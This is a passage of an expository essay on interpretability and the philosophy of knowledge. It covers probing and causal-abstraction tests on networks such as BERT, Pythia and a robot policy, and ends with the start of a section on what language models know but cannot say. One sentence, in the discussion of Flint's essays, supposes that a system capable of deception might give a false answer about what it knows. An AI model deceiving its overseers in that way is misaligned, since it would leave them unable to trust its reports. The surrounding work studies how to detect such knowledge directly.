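| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after the boundary information was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last. BERT improved only when it could see the words it was predicting. When they were hidden, as they mostly are in training, removing the boundary information lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, more than random removal did.

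Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with the effect of removal (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). But six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, since the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The figure is also strongly affected by dependency labels. Removing them took out 738 of a vector's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises the correlation to about 0.58. The phrase boundaries are therefore better evidence than the correlation that a property can be readable but unused.

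In a second control, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, word accuracy recovered fully, to 97.3%. For dependency labels it recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information as well.

The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a later non-linear step might still recover the property. Elazar and colleagues say that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. This claim is too strong for linear probes, because later layers can use information that these probes miss, as they did in ResNet-50.

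### Swapping one variable

Removing a property from a representation can show that it matters to the network's behaviour, but not what the network does with it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. An experimenter writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, changes one of the algorithm's variables, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output.

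Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, a natural algorithm is

B₁ = 1 if a₁ = a₂, and 0 otherwise,

B₂ = 1 if a₃ = a₄, and 0 otherwise,

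answer = yes if B₁ = B₂, and no otherwise.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, p = |a₁ − a₂| and q = |a₃ − a₄|, and outputs yes when they are equal. To test the hypothesis that p carries B₁, we can use a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), and a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0). In the base, the first pair matches and the second differs, so the network outputs no. In the source, the first pair differs.

If we run the algorithm on the base but with the source's value of B₁, both pairs count as different, so the algorithm predicts yes. The matching change in the network is to copy p from the source run into the base run. This changes p from 0 to 1, and q is already 1, so the network also answers yes.

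Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Suppose the network also had a third unit that recorded whether the first pair matched, but no other part of the network used it. A probe would score 100% on that unit, but copying its value from the source would leave the answer at "no".

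Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own unit. If this one had stored p + q and p − q instead, neither unit alone would carry B₁. The experimenter would then need an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the network's state into new coordinates. The experimenter translates the state, swaps one coordinate, translates the state back and lets the network finish. A method called distributed alignment search learns the map by gradient descent, usually allowing only rotations. In a network trained on the pairs task, Geiger and other researchers (2024) found no set of units that matched the algorithm's variables, but found a rotation that revealed those variables.

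The map between the variables and the network is part of the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the outputs doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

### What the map can add

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that does the pairs task differently. It stores two bits. The first, d₁, records whether the first pair matches. The second, d₂, is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. The output copies d₂, and nothing uses d₁.

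This circuit passes the test with the map

B₁ = d₁, and B₂ = 1 if d₁ = d₂ (otherwise 0).

On the base input above, d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0, so the map gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. We then replace B₁ with the source's value, 0. To translate back, the map sets d₁ to B₁ and d₂ to 1 if B₁ = B₂. B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so d₂ becomes 1 and the circuit answers yes, as the algorithm predicts. But the circuit gives this answer without ever comparing the two pairs, because the map compared them when translating back.

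Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map always exists if any reversible function is allowed. Any algorithm that solves a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that the swaps use only values that real inputs can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
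- Every layer is input-injective, so different inputs produce different states.
- Every layer is output-surjective, so for each possible output there is some state that would lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second property for almost all GPT-style transformers. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to ever rank certain words first, but this seems rare in practice.

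The proof builds the map one layer at a time. A single variable, B₁, and the 16 possible inputs of the pairs task are enough to show how. Because the layer is injective, each state identifies its input. The map can therefore send the state to two coordinates, one that holds B₁ and one that still identifies the whole input. This fixes the map at 16 points. Swapping B₁ can also produce 16 combinations that never occur in an ordinary run, because B₁ has the wrong value for the input. The map must send each of these back to a state, which can be any state not already taken. By surjectivity, some state makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, so the map can use that one. Many such states exist, since a small change in a state usually leaves the network's answer the same.

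Such a map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

They therefore tried to learn such maps by gradient descent, using reversible neural networks. They compared linear and non-linear maps on a version of the pairs task in which each object was a vector of four numbers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it fell sharply in the third layer, so the usual linear search might suggest that the variables were no longer there. The non-linear maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

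For one algorithm, which stores the first object and computes everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small for this algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", which the model has to complete with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second clause begins with the first or the second of the two names. They looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task, but the alignment map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the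 task.

Training reduced how complicated the map had to be. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model.

So a perfect score doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but the complexity of the map does. Measuring description length led to a similar conclusion about probes. The causal test was meant to avoid arguments about which readouts are too powerful, but researchers still have to decide which alignment maps are too powerful. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The test rules out nothing if every map is allowed, but if only linear maps are allowed, it may miss variables that the network encodes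 in other ways.

Sutter and colleagues feel that the linear results favour the linear representation hypothesis, because the linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance most closely, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

### Linear maps can mislead as well

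A year later, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that restricting the maps to linear ones isn't enough. Its example is a false rule of English, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent language model follows this rule, but a linear map can make it look as if one does.

Suppose that a state has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the network ignores it. The second, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n = −1. Take the linear map

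(g, n) → (g, n − g).

A masculine base sentence, (−1, −1), becomes (−1, 0), and a feminine source sentence, (1, −1), becomes (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 0). Adding the first coordinate to the second translates this back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the network now predicts a plural verb. Swapping the other way gives n = −3 and a singular verb, as the false rule predicts. The swaps work because the map links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if the inputs are well enough separated along the first direction and the second steers the output reliably. Under stricter conditions, even a rotation can create one.

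They found a map of this kind for gender and verb number in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The false rule is easy to reject because the unaltered model breaks it. Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B can add two-digit numbers, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues made the swaps work by adding an arbitrary linear transformation of just two coordinates.

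They then moved states around in those two dimensions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In a real case of verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned. Deleting both dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The two dimensions were therefore enough to control the answer but hardly necessary for accurate addition. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use them, because a network can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

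### Asking the map to generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and much of what follows from it. They say that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that a suitable map can find in it, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than just explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

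For example, a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces may be using the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. If so, the child should also succeed when one of the pairs consists of arrows, provided they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child is instead using a lookup table for shapes and faces, we can't predict how they will do with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

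An experiment in the 2025 paper supports Geiger and colleagues. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, their non-linear map had low accuracy. Geiger and colleagues also find it reassuring that the maps were hard to learn, but that was true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. For the others, the non-linear maps learned well.

The reply doesn't specify how new the inputs have to be. The perfect scores on untrained models came from held-out sentences, so those maps had already generalised in the ordinary sense. The parasite features also worked on held-out examples, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Testing with new names exposed one bad map, but someone had to think of changing the names, just as someone has to think of the right control task for a probe. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions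 on maps to differ between kinds of system and task. Researchers can use generalisation as a reason to prefer some maps to others, but not to decide in advance which family of maps to allow.

### Three tests on a robot

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) separates three claims about a linear probe. A quantity is weakly decodable if the probe predicts it on new data of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe is still accurate when someone changes the inputs the quantity depends on. It is steerable if changing the probe's reading changes what the system does. A probe might predict the height of a red mug correctly only because the mug was the target in every training example. Asking the robot to pick up a blue bowl instead would show whether the probe's output changes to match the instruction.

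They studied task progress in π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They measured progress as the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The data covered ten tasks, with 500 recorded attempts at each.

A linear probe on the earliest layer of the language model decoded progress with an R² of 0.95. Probes of many sizes also did much better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

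The same probe failed the second test. When the researchers changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple, but kept the images of a robot moving the pear, the probe's readings hardly changed. It was probably using only the images. They then trained another probe on layer 10, adding examples with altered instructions and labelling them as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable, but their definition requires a probe that generalises without retraining, and they had trained this one on the kind of change they used to test it. The no-progress labels were also guesses, since a robot moving the pear might be getting closer to the apple by accident.

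To test steerability, they went back to the earliest layer and shifted its state z along the probe's weights w:

z′ = z + (δ / ‖w‖²) w,

which changes the probe's reading by exactly δ. They chose δ to move the robot ahead by a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions didn't come to resemble those from later in the task. The researchers conclude that progress isn't steerable. The test covered five demonstrations and one layer, and it used a direction that ignores the instruction. The model might still track progress in some other form, or in a later layer. So a failure to steer isn't proof that a network doesn't use the information, and the parasite features show that success isn't proof that it does.

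### Readers other than the network

The progress probe was still useful. A robot in an unfamiliar situation tends to stop making progress, so Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's reading with how far the robot should have got by then. They report that this detected unfamiliar situations about as well as methods trained on labelled examples of them. An engineer who relies on such a monitor needs the information to be readable, whether or not the robot uses it.

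The same is true of anyone who adapts a network later. BERT may not need phrase boundaries in its last layer to predict words, but a developer who wants to mark phrases can find the boundaries there with a linear readout. The property that Ravichander and colleagues held constant was useless only for their training data. If the network is fine-tuned on new data in which the property predicts the answer, it doesn't have to learn to detect the property from scratch. Geiger and colleagues say one aim of a good explanation is to predict what a system will do after further training, and a description limited to what the network uses today would leave out such information.

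## Does knowing something require being able to get at it?

Even if experimenters showed that a network uses some information, that wouldn't settle whether the network knows it, because people disagree about what knowing requires. Philosophers have long had a version of this dispute about human knowledge, because the standard formal account implies that everyone knows facts that would take them a lifetime to work out.

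### Knowing everything that follows

The account goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A person knows P if P is true in every world compatible with what she knows. If P logically implies Q, then Q is true in every world where P is true. Q is therefore true in every world compatible with what she knows, so by the definition she knows Q as well. On this account, anyone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory also knows every theorem that follows from them.

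Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies that he can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The problem also arises outside mathematics and games. Robert Stalnaker pointed out that a logically omniscient person could learn nothing by thinking over facts she already knew, although philosophers spend most of their time doing this.

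Mutual information has the same feature, because it ignores the work a reader must do to extract the information. If the axioms imply a theorem, they leave no uncertainty about it, however long the shortest proof is.

### Explicit and implicit belief

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) argued that possible-worlds accounts were a poor basis for the knowledge bases that AI researchers were building. He proposed that an agent has a fairly small set of explicit beliefs and an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes everything that follows from the explicit beliefs. His logic has a separate operator for each kind.

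He replaced possible worlds with situations to stop explicit beliefs from multiplying. Unlike a world, a situation can leave a claim undecided or make it both true and false. Suppose Ann explicitly believes that the shop is open (p), and that either the shop isn't open or Ben is working (not-p or q). In every possible world where both beliefs are true, Ben is working. But a situation that makes p both true and false supports both beliefs even if it doesn't support q. Ann can therefore believe implicitly that Ben is working without believing it explicitly.

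Levesque also wanted a logic that a computer could use. Written as sets of alternatives, Ann's beliefs are {p} and {not-p, q}. Another set counts as an explicit belief only if it contains every alternative in one of these two, which is quick to check. The set {q} fails this test. But {p, r} passes for any claim r, so Ann explicitly believes that the shop is open or the moon is hollow, even if she has never thought about the moon. In this logic, she fails to draw a conclusion because she hasn't ruled out an impossible situation, but the more likely reason is that she hasn't thought it through.

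Later logicians distinguished explicit from implicit belief in other ways. In *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, Giordani says the standard approach treats explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness, and offers an alternative. In *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, Lorini and Romero define an agent's explicit beliefs as the items in a stored list, and its implicit beliefs as whatever it could deduce from that list.

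Aaronson considers it a "vacuous" solution to say that a person's knowledge is just a list of the sentences she knows. Such a list can leave things out, but it doesn't explain how or why she knows the sentences on it.

### Stored or available

Someone may also be unable to find an item on the list when she needs it. In Aaronson's example, most people have probably come across and stored the fact that 91 isn't prime, but may need some time to retrieve it. They can say at once that 83,190 isn't prime, even though they have probably never considered the question and so have no stored answer.

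Stalnaker (1991) distinguished the information that a person stores from the information available to her. But he saw a difficulty in using availability to define knowledge, because the same fact can be available in answer to one question and not another. Many people can check in their heads whether 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but most of them will be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, even though the answer is the same fact. "Do you know what the prime factors of 1591 are or not?" Stalnaker asked, in a passage that Aaronson quotes.

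Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo hold that to predict or explain what people do, we have to say which information is available to them for which purpose, not just what information they have. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they would immediately spell "dreamt" correctly if asked. The spelling is available to them for writing the word but not for finding it by its last letters. On this view, Stalnaker's question has no single answer, because the factors are available for checking a product but not for naming them. V-information similarly has no value until someone specifies a reader, but on Elga and Rayo's view access varies between tasks even for the same person.

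A complete table of the information available to her for each task might predict her behaviour very well, but it would not explain why some information is unavailable for a given task. Explaining that requires describing the work the task involves.

### Explicit means quick to use

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, included the work of retrieving information in the definition of explicitness. He contrasted a structural view, based on a representation's form, with a process view, based on how a system retrieves the information. He thought our intuitions about the distinction were inconsistent, and proposed constant-time processing as the criterion. Roughly, information is explicit if the number of steps needed to retrieve it doesn't grow with the amount stored.

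If a shop lists 1,000 prices in ascending order, the lowest price is the first entry, as it would be in a list of a million. If the list is in random order, finding the lowest price takes 999 comparisons. Both lists contain the same prices, but only the ordered one makes the lowest explicit. Some neuroscientists call a property explicit only if a linear readout can extract it. This is a similar idea, because a neuron can add up its weighted inputs in one step.

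The criterion is strict. Repeatedly halving a list ordered by price shows whether any item costs £4.99 in about 10 steps for 1,000 prices and 20 for a million. Because the number of steps grows with the list, the answer isn't explicit by this criterion, even though 20 steps is few. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a middle position that keeps a structural requirement but allows degrees of explicitness.

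Psychologists use "explicit" and "implicit" for a different distinction. Kirsh (2009) explains in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* that they usually call knowledge explicit if a person can put it into words. A cyclist may have quick and reliable access to her sense of balance but have nothing useful to say about it.

### Two descriptions of a prime

Aaronson's argument begins with a puzzle about large numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was

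p = 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1,

which has almost 13 million digits. Now let p′ be the first prime larger than p. A theorem guarantees that there is a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double, so p′ exists. The description fits only one number, and that number is prime by definition. Anyone could write a program that is certain to print its digits eventually. But nobody would accept p′ as a new record, because we don't seem to know p′ in the way that we know p.

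Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have an algorithm that writes out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but no similarly efficient algorithm that provably does this for the next prime. We can test the numbers after p one by one, but nobody has proved a good limit on how far we might have to search.

Hewitt, who borrows the example, points out that we know the next even number after a given even number just as well as the given one, so the words "the next one" aren't the problem. The problem also isn't a lack of Shannon information, since both descriptions leave no uncertainty about the number.

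Whether p′ counts as known depends on what mathematicians have proved. Aaronson's criterion requires an efficient algorithm, meaning one that runs in polynomial time. Cramér's conjecture implies that the gap between neighbouring primes with n digits never exceeds roughly n², so a proof of it would put a polynomial limit on the search for p′. Aaronson accepts that p′ would then be a known prime by his criterion, even though nobody would have seen any of its digits. The search would still be very long, because primes of this size are on average about 30 million apart. Having a polynomial-time algorithm is therefore a much weaker requirement than being able to produce the answer today.

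### Knowing a method

Aaronson suggests that when we ask whether someone knows Spanish, we are asking whether she has an internal method for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time, not whether she knows any particular sentence. He thinks much of what we call knowing facts is like this too. Someone can know that 43 × 37 = 1591 because she has a quick method for multiplying, but given only 1591, she may not know its factors because she has no quick method for factoring. For large numbers, nobody else has one either.

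Someone who can compute two functions quickly can also compute their sum quickly, but Alan Cobham's work from 1965 shows that combining such steps would not let her compute everything, so omniscience does not return. Cobham started from simple functions, such as addition and multiplication, and gave rules for building new ones, for instance by feeding the output of one function into another or by repeating a step a limited number of times. The rules generate exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, so applying them repeatedly never produces a function that takes longer.

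Aaronson raises several objections to his own proposal, including that someone who already "knows" every polynomial-time function would seem to have no algorithms left to learn. He replies that she might have the ability without realising it, or might have the right algorithm without knowing what it computes. The proposal still implies some omniscience, but it explains the cases where a person can't answer because no fast method exists.

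A question can also belong to more than one family. "Is 432,150 composite?" is a case of "Is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and also of "Is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find easy. Aaronson concludes that a person knows the answer only if she has a fast method for some family that includes the question and recognises that the question belongs to that family. In this example, she has to notice the last digit as well as have the method.

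Chess is the most awkward case. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, far too many for any computer. But the board has a fixed size, so the number of steps is a constant, and any constant counts as polynomial. By this standard, everyone who knows the rules knows how to play perfectly. Aaronson answers that constants this large rarely decide whether a problem is feasible, but that is little help with chess, the example that made omniscience look absurd. He accepts that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem in general. It gives a satisfactory answer only as questions grow without bound.

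### The waterfall that plays chess

Hilary Putnam and John Searle gave versions of an argument that a physical process computes something only relative to an observer. Suppose the laws of physics carry each of n possible initial states of a waterfall to a different final state. An observer can choose any function σ that rearranges the numbers from 1 to n, including one that represents a chess program under a suitable code. The observer then labels the initial states 1 to n, and labels the final state that follows from state i with σ(i). Under these labels the waterfall computes σ, so it plays chess.

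Aaronson points out that to play chess with the waterfall, we would need one procedure to turn a chess position into an initial state and another to turn the final state back into a move. To label each final state correctly, someone has to know σ(i), which means working out the chess moves first. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about as much time and memory. If so, the translation procedures do all the computation needed to choose a move, whoever is observing.

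Measuring mutual information doesn't reveal the problem. If each board position corresponds to a different initial state of the water, and each initial state leads to a different final state, then the final state determines the position and therefore the best move. The water at the bottom contains full information about the best move, just as the board position did.

Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in identifying the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They test whether a solver for one problem helps to solve all the others, but they restrict the translation between problems, for example by limiting it to a very small working memory. If the translation could use polynomial time, it could solve the new problem itself and ignore the solver, so every problem would pass the test. Aaronson concludes from this that a claim of equivalence between two computations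 is empty unless the translation is too weak to solve either problem on its own.

Both probes and alignment maps are translations in this sense. Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps could make even untrained networks appear to run an algorithm, so the maps must have been doing the computation. A log-linear probe that reads a XOR b from a representation passes Aaronson's test, because it couldn't have computed XOR from a and b by itself. A large neural network that reads the same bit fails the test, because it could have. The representation may still have made the bit easy to read, but the network's success isn't evidence of that.

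### Three boxes

Hewitt applies this line of thought to neural networks using a logic problem called 3SAT. The task is to decide whether a formula with n variables is true under any of the 2ⁿ ways of setting each variable to true or false. Checking one assignment is quick, but no known method can always quickly find one that works, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Hewitt imagines three boxes that take in a formula and return something:

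- The gold box returns an assignment in zeros and ones. It makes the formula true whenever any assignment would.
- The unk box returns the same kind of answer in the words "blep" and "fren". A coin toss at the time the box was built decided which word means 1.
- The id box returns a serial number, different for each formula.

A reader who has the formula already has all the Shannon information about whether an assignment exists, so none of the boxes can add any. The boxes differ in how much work they leave her. With the gold box, she checks a single assignment. With the unk box, she checks at most two, one for each way of reading the words. With the id box, she still has to do the whole search.

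Hewitt's intuition is that the gold box and the unk box have knowledge of 3SAT and the id box doesn't. He thinks neural networks are often like the unk box: they have done much of the computation and stored the result in an unfamiliar code, which a probe then translates. From this he concludes more generally that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". "Easier" means easier than predicting from the input or some other baseline, and he developed conditional probing to make such comparisons.

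A system that preserves an explicit answer from its input is a problem for the thesis. Suppose a network's input includes the sentence "The cat is black", and the network keeps this information in an equally readable form. The network hasn't made the colour easier to predict, so according to the thesis it doesn't know the colour. But we would say that a person who read and remembered the sentence knew the colour. Hewitt partly allows for this, since he says that we detect knowledge relative to what the input already gave us. His comparison therefore seems better for measuring how much a system has contributed than for deciding what it knows.

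### Unused knowledge and moving targets

Hewitt considers the objection that a system might never use what it makes easier to predict. He replies that people now adapt one network to many tasks, so what they can easily extract from it is worth knowing even if the network never uses it.

This is a good reason to measure extractability, but it doesn't show that extractable information is knowledge. A printed table of logarithms makes long multiplications much easier, but hardly anyone would say that the table knows the answers. Hewitt leaves open whether something that isn't an agent can know anything. In places he says more cautiously that a system "may contain knowledge", as we do say of books and tables.

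He also considers the objection that a network would come to know more whenever someone invented a better way of extracting information from it, even if the network stayed the same. One of his answers is to accept this. The other is that the better method existed before anyone thought of it, so the network had the knowledge all along and earlier experiments had found only a lower bound on what it knew.

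The second answer works only if we limit which readouts count. Mathematically, there exists an enormous table that gives the right answer for every serial number from the id box. If the existence of any readout were enough, the id box would count as knowing as much as the gold box, and we would be back to measuring mutual information. If we fix the readout family, for example, the V-information for that family is a fixed amount, and experimenters just get better at estimating it.

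If knowledge is defined by comparison with the input, a representation can also lose knowledge when readers find better methods. If someone discovered a fast algorithm for 3SAT, readers could solve the formulas directly, and the gold box would no longer make anything much easier. Under the thesis, the box would then know nothing about 3SAT, even though it would still return the same correct answers.

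### Rocks, recorders and a sunken map

In a series of six online essays, *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to build up in a region of space. His motivation, given in the opening essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, is that he would like to be able to tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly learned human psychology. He doesn't want to rely on asking it, because a system capable of deception might give a false answer.

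Flint rejects mutual information as a definition of knowledge, though it seems a natural candidate because it doesn't depend on how a region encodes what it holds. His counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light from the Earth keeps striking the rock and changing its surface at the subatomic level, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, which he doesn't think is knowledge. Counting only high-level states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer's memory, excludes the rock but has the unwelcome result that a computer that merely records everything acquires more knowledge than a person who forgets the details but builds a model she can act on.

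In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint tries to define knowledge by its effect on behaviour. For example, a go-kart might use a camera to plan its turns. If someone swaps a right-hand bend for a left-hand one just as the kart enters it, the kart will take the bend worse than if it had been left-handed all along, because the kart has already prepared to turn right. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well either way. Adding a data recorder to the simple kart raises its mutual information with the track but doesn't change how it drives. By this test, only the kart that plans its turns has accumulated knowledge of the bend.

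Flint rejects this definition too, using the example of a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline but which sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so the test detects no knowledge, yet Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board. One commenter replied that the same could be said of the data recorder, since someone could retrieve it and find accurate readings. The commenter distinguished how much knowledge a region contains from how easily a particular agent can extract it, and noted that using a map takes less computation than working out the shape of a track from sensor readings.

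A comment by johnswentworth on the same essay by Flint describes information as the removal of a constraint. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way. A note whose symbols differ between the two kinds removes that constraint, but only if he can act differently depending on the symbols. If the note were in a cipher he couldn't read, he would still have to treat both kinds the same way.

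### In defence of mutual information

The most sustained defence came from the commenter duck_master, who argued under the opening essay that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world. On this view, Flint's rock holds knowledge of human affairs if we consider it in full quantum detail. If we consider it as an ordinary lump of stone, it holds only such facts as its rough chemical make-up. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent under this definition. duck_master replied that an object lacks knowledge of a particular fact when it has no relationship to that fact. TAG then asked whether rocks have some knowledge after all, which duck_master had already accepted in their first comment.

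Even duck_master didn't extend the definition to mathematics. The product 384,384 × 20,201 was never uncertain in Shannon's sense, but duck_master didn't know it before typing it into a calculator. For abstract facts like this, duck_master proposes a test that requires access to the information. An agent knows something if it gives the right answer when suitably asked, or would bet on it with high confidence.

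Flint replied that he cared about what a system could act on, so duck_master added a second notion, actionable knowledge. It requires a representation simple enough for an agent to use easily. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes (scrambled summaries that are infeasible to reverse) would have knowledge of what it had observed but couldn't act on it. Flint answered that simplicity alone doesn't make a representation useful for action. Notches in wood that record the moon's path are very simple, but they are much less useful for action than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics.

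Under the same essay, Chloe Thompson tried to capture usability with program length. Her measure was

K(x) − K(x | r),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | r) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given the object r. She soon withdrew the proposal. She had wanted to measure how hard the information is to use, but a short program can take an impossibly long time to run. She also found that the average of her measure is close to Shannon's mutual information, which Flint had already considered.

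Flint also describes a computer that uses a camera to find an object. Light from the object strikes the computer's case as well as the camera, so the case also acquires mutual information with the object's position. One commenter questioned this, because unknown influences may also act on the case and obscure the traces the light leaves, as the random key obscures the message in a one-time pad. Another accepted mutual information as the most basic form of knowledge and proposed building richer forms on it. Information would be accessible relative to a goal if it made the system better at pursuing that goal. Flint liked the approach but replied that it would require defining a goal in physical terms.

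### What the arguments show about information

Flint told duck_master that he was looking for something both informative and ready for action, and that calling it "knowledge" might stretch the usual meaning of the word. He still used "information" for what the rock has. His counterexamples are therefore no reason to change Shannon's definition, and one can consistently say that the rock has the information but lacks the knowledge.

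The same is true of Aaronson's examples. The primes show that a description can determine a number without giving us knowledge of it, and the waterfall shows that a process can determine the best move without playing chess. Neither conclusion conflicts with the claim that information is whatever determines the answer. Only Hewitt goes further, arguing that mutual information is a poor theoretical basis for probing. His argument adds the premise that probing is meant to measure the useful work a network has done. Shannon's measure can still be the right one for other purposes, such as guaranteeing privacy.

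Philosophers had a way from the beginning to separate having information from being able to get at it. Hintikka considered reading his "knows" operator as describing what follows from a person's knowledge, not the knowledge itself, although he didn't favour this reading. Levesque adopted it for implicit belief. On this reading, logical omniscience is no longer a problem, because someone who has the information that P also has the information that Q, if P implies Q, whether or not she ever thinks of Q. Calling this "information" is a choice of terminology, but people can in fact have it and still be unable to answer whether Q is true.

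It is harder to say how much access knowledge requires. A woman who can't recall a colleague's name at a party but remembers it in the taxi home presumably knew it all evening, and a sleeping man still knows his address, so knowledge can't require immediate access. But if access after any amount of thought were enough, every beginner would know whether White can force a win at chess. Elga and Rayo avoid drawing a single line by listing what information is available for each task. Aaronson draws a precise line at polynomial time, but this would still count the beginner as knowing, because chess on a standard board can be solved in constant time, however large.

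The sunken map suggests that it also matters whose access we mean. The map still records the shape of the coastline, and a sailor who recovered it could read it in a minute, but nobody knows the coastline from it now. We say that a map contains knowledge if some suitable reader could learn from it, so the claim depends on which readers we have in mind. For a person to know something, she has to be able to get at it herself.

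## What does a language model know that it cannot say?

Researchers can test whether a language model knows a fact without relying on the answer it generates. They can compare the probabilities it gives to different answers, train a probe on its activations, or fine-tune a copy of it to answer questions. These methods often give different results for the same fact.

### Facts a model can recite but not report

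A language model that correctly outputs Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography or seen the same question during training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) separated these possibilities by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography described six attributes in a fixed order, including the person's birth date, university and employer.

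They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but not on any questions about them. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model the form of the questions, but the facts it needed for the test had to come from the biographies.

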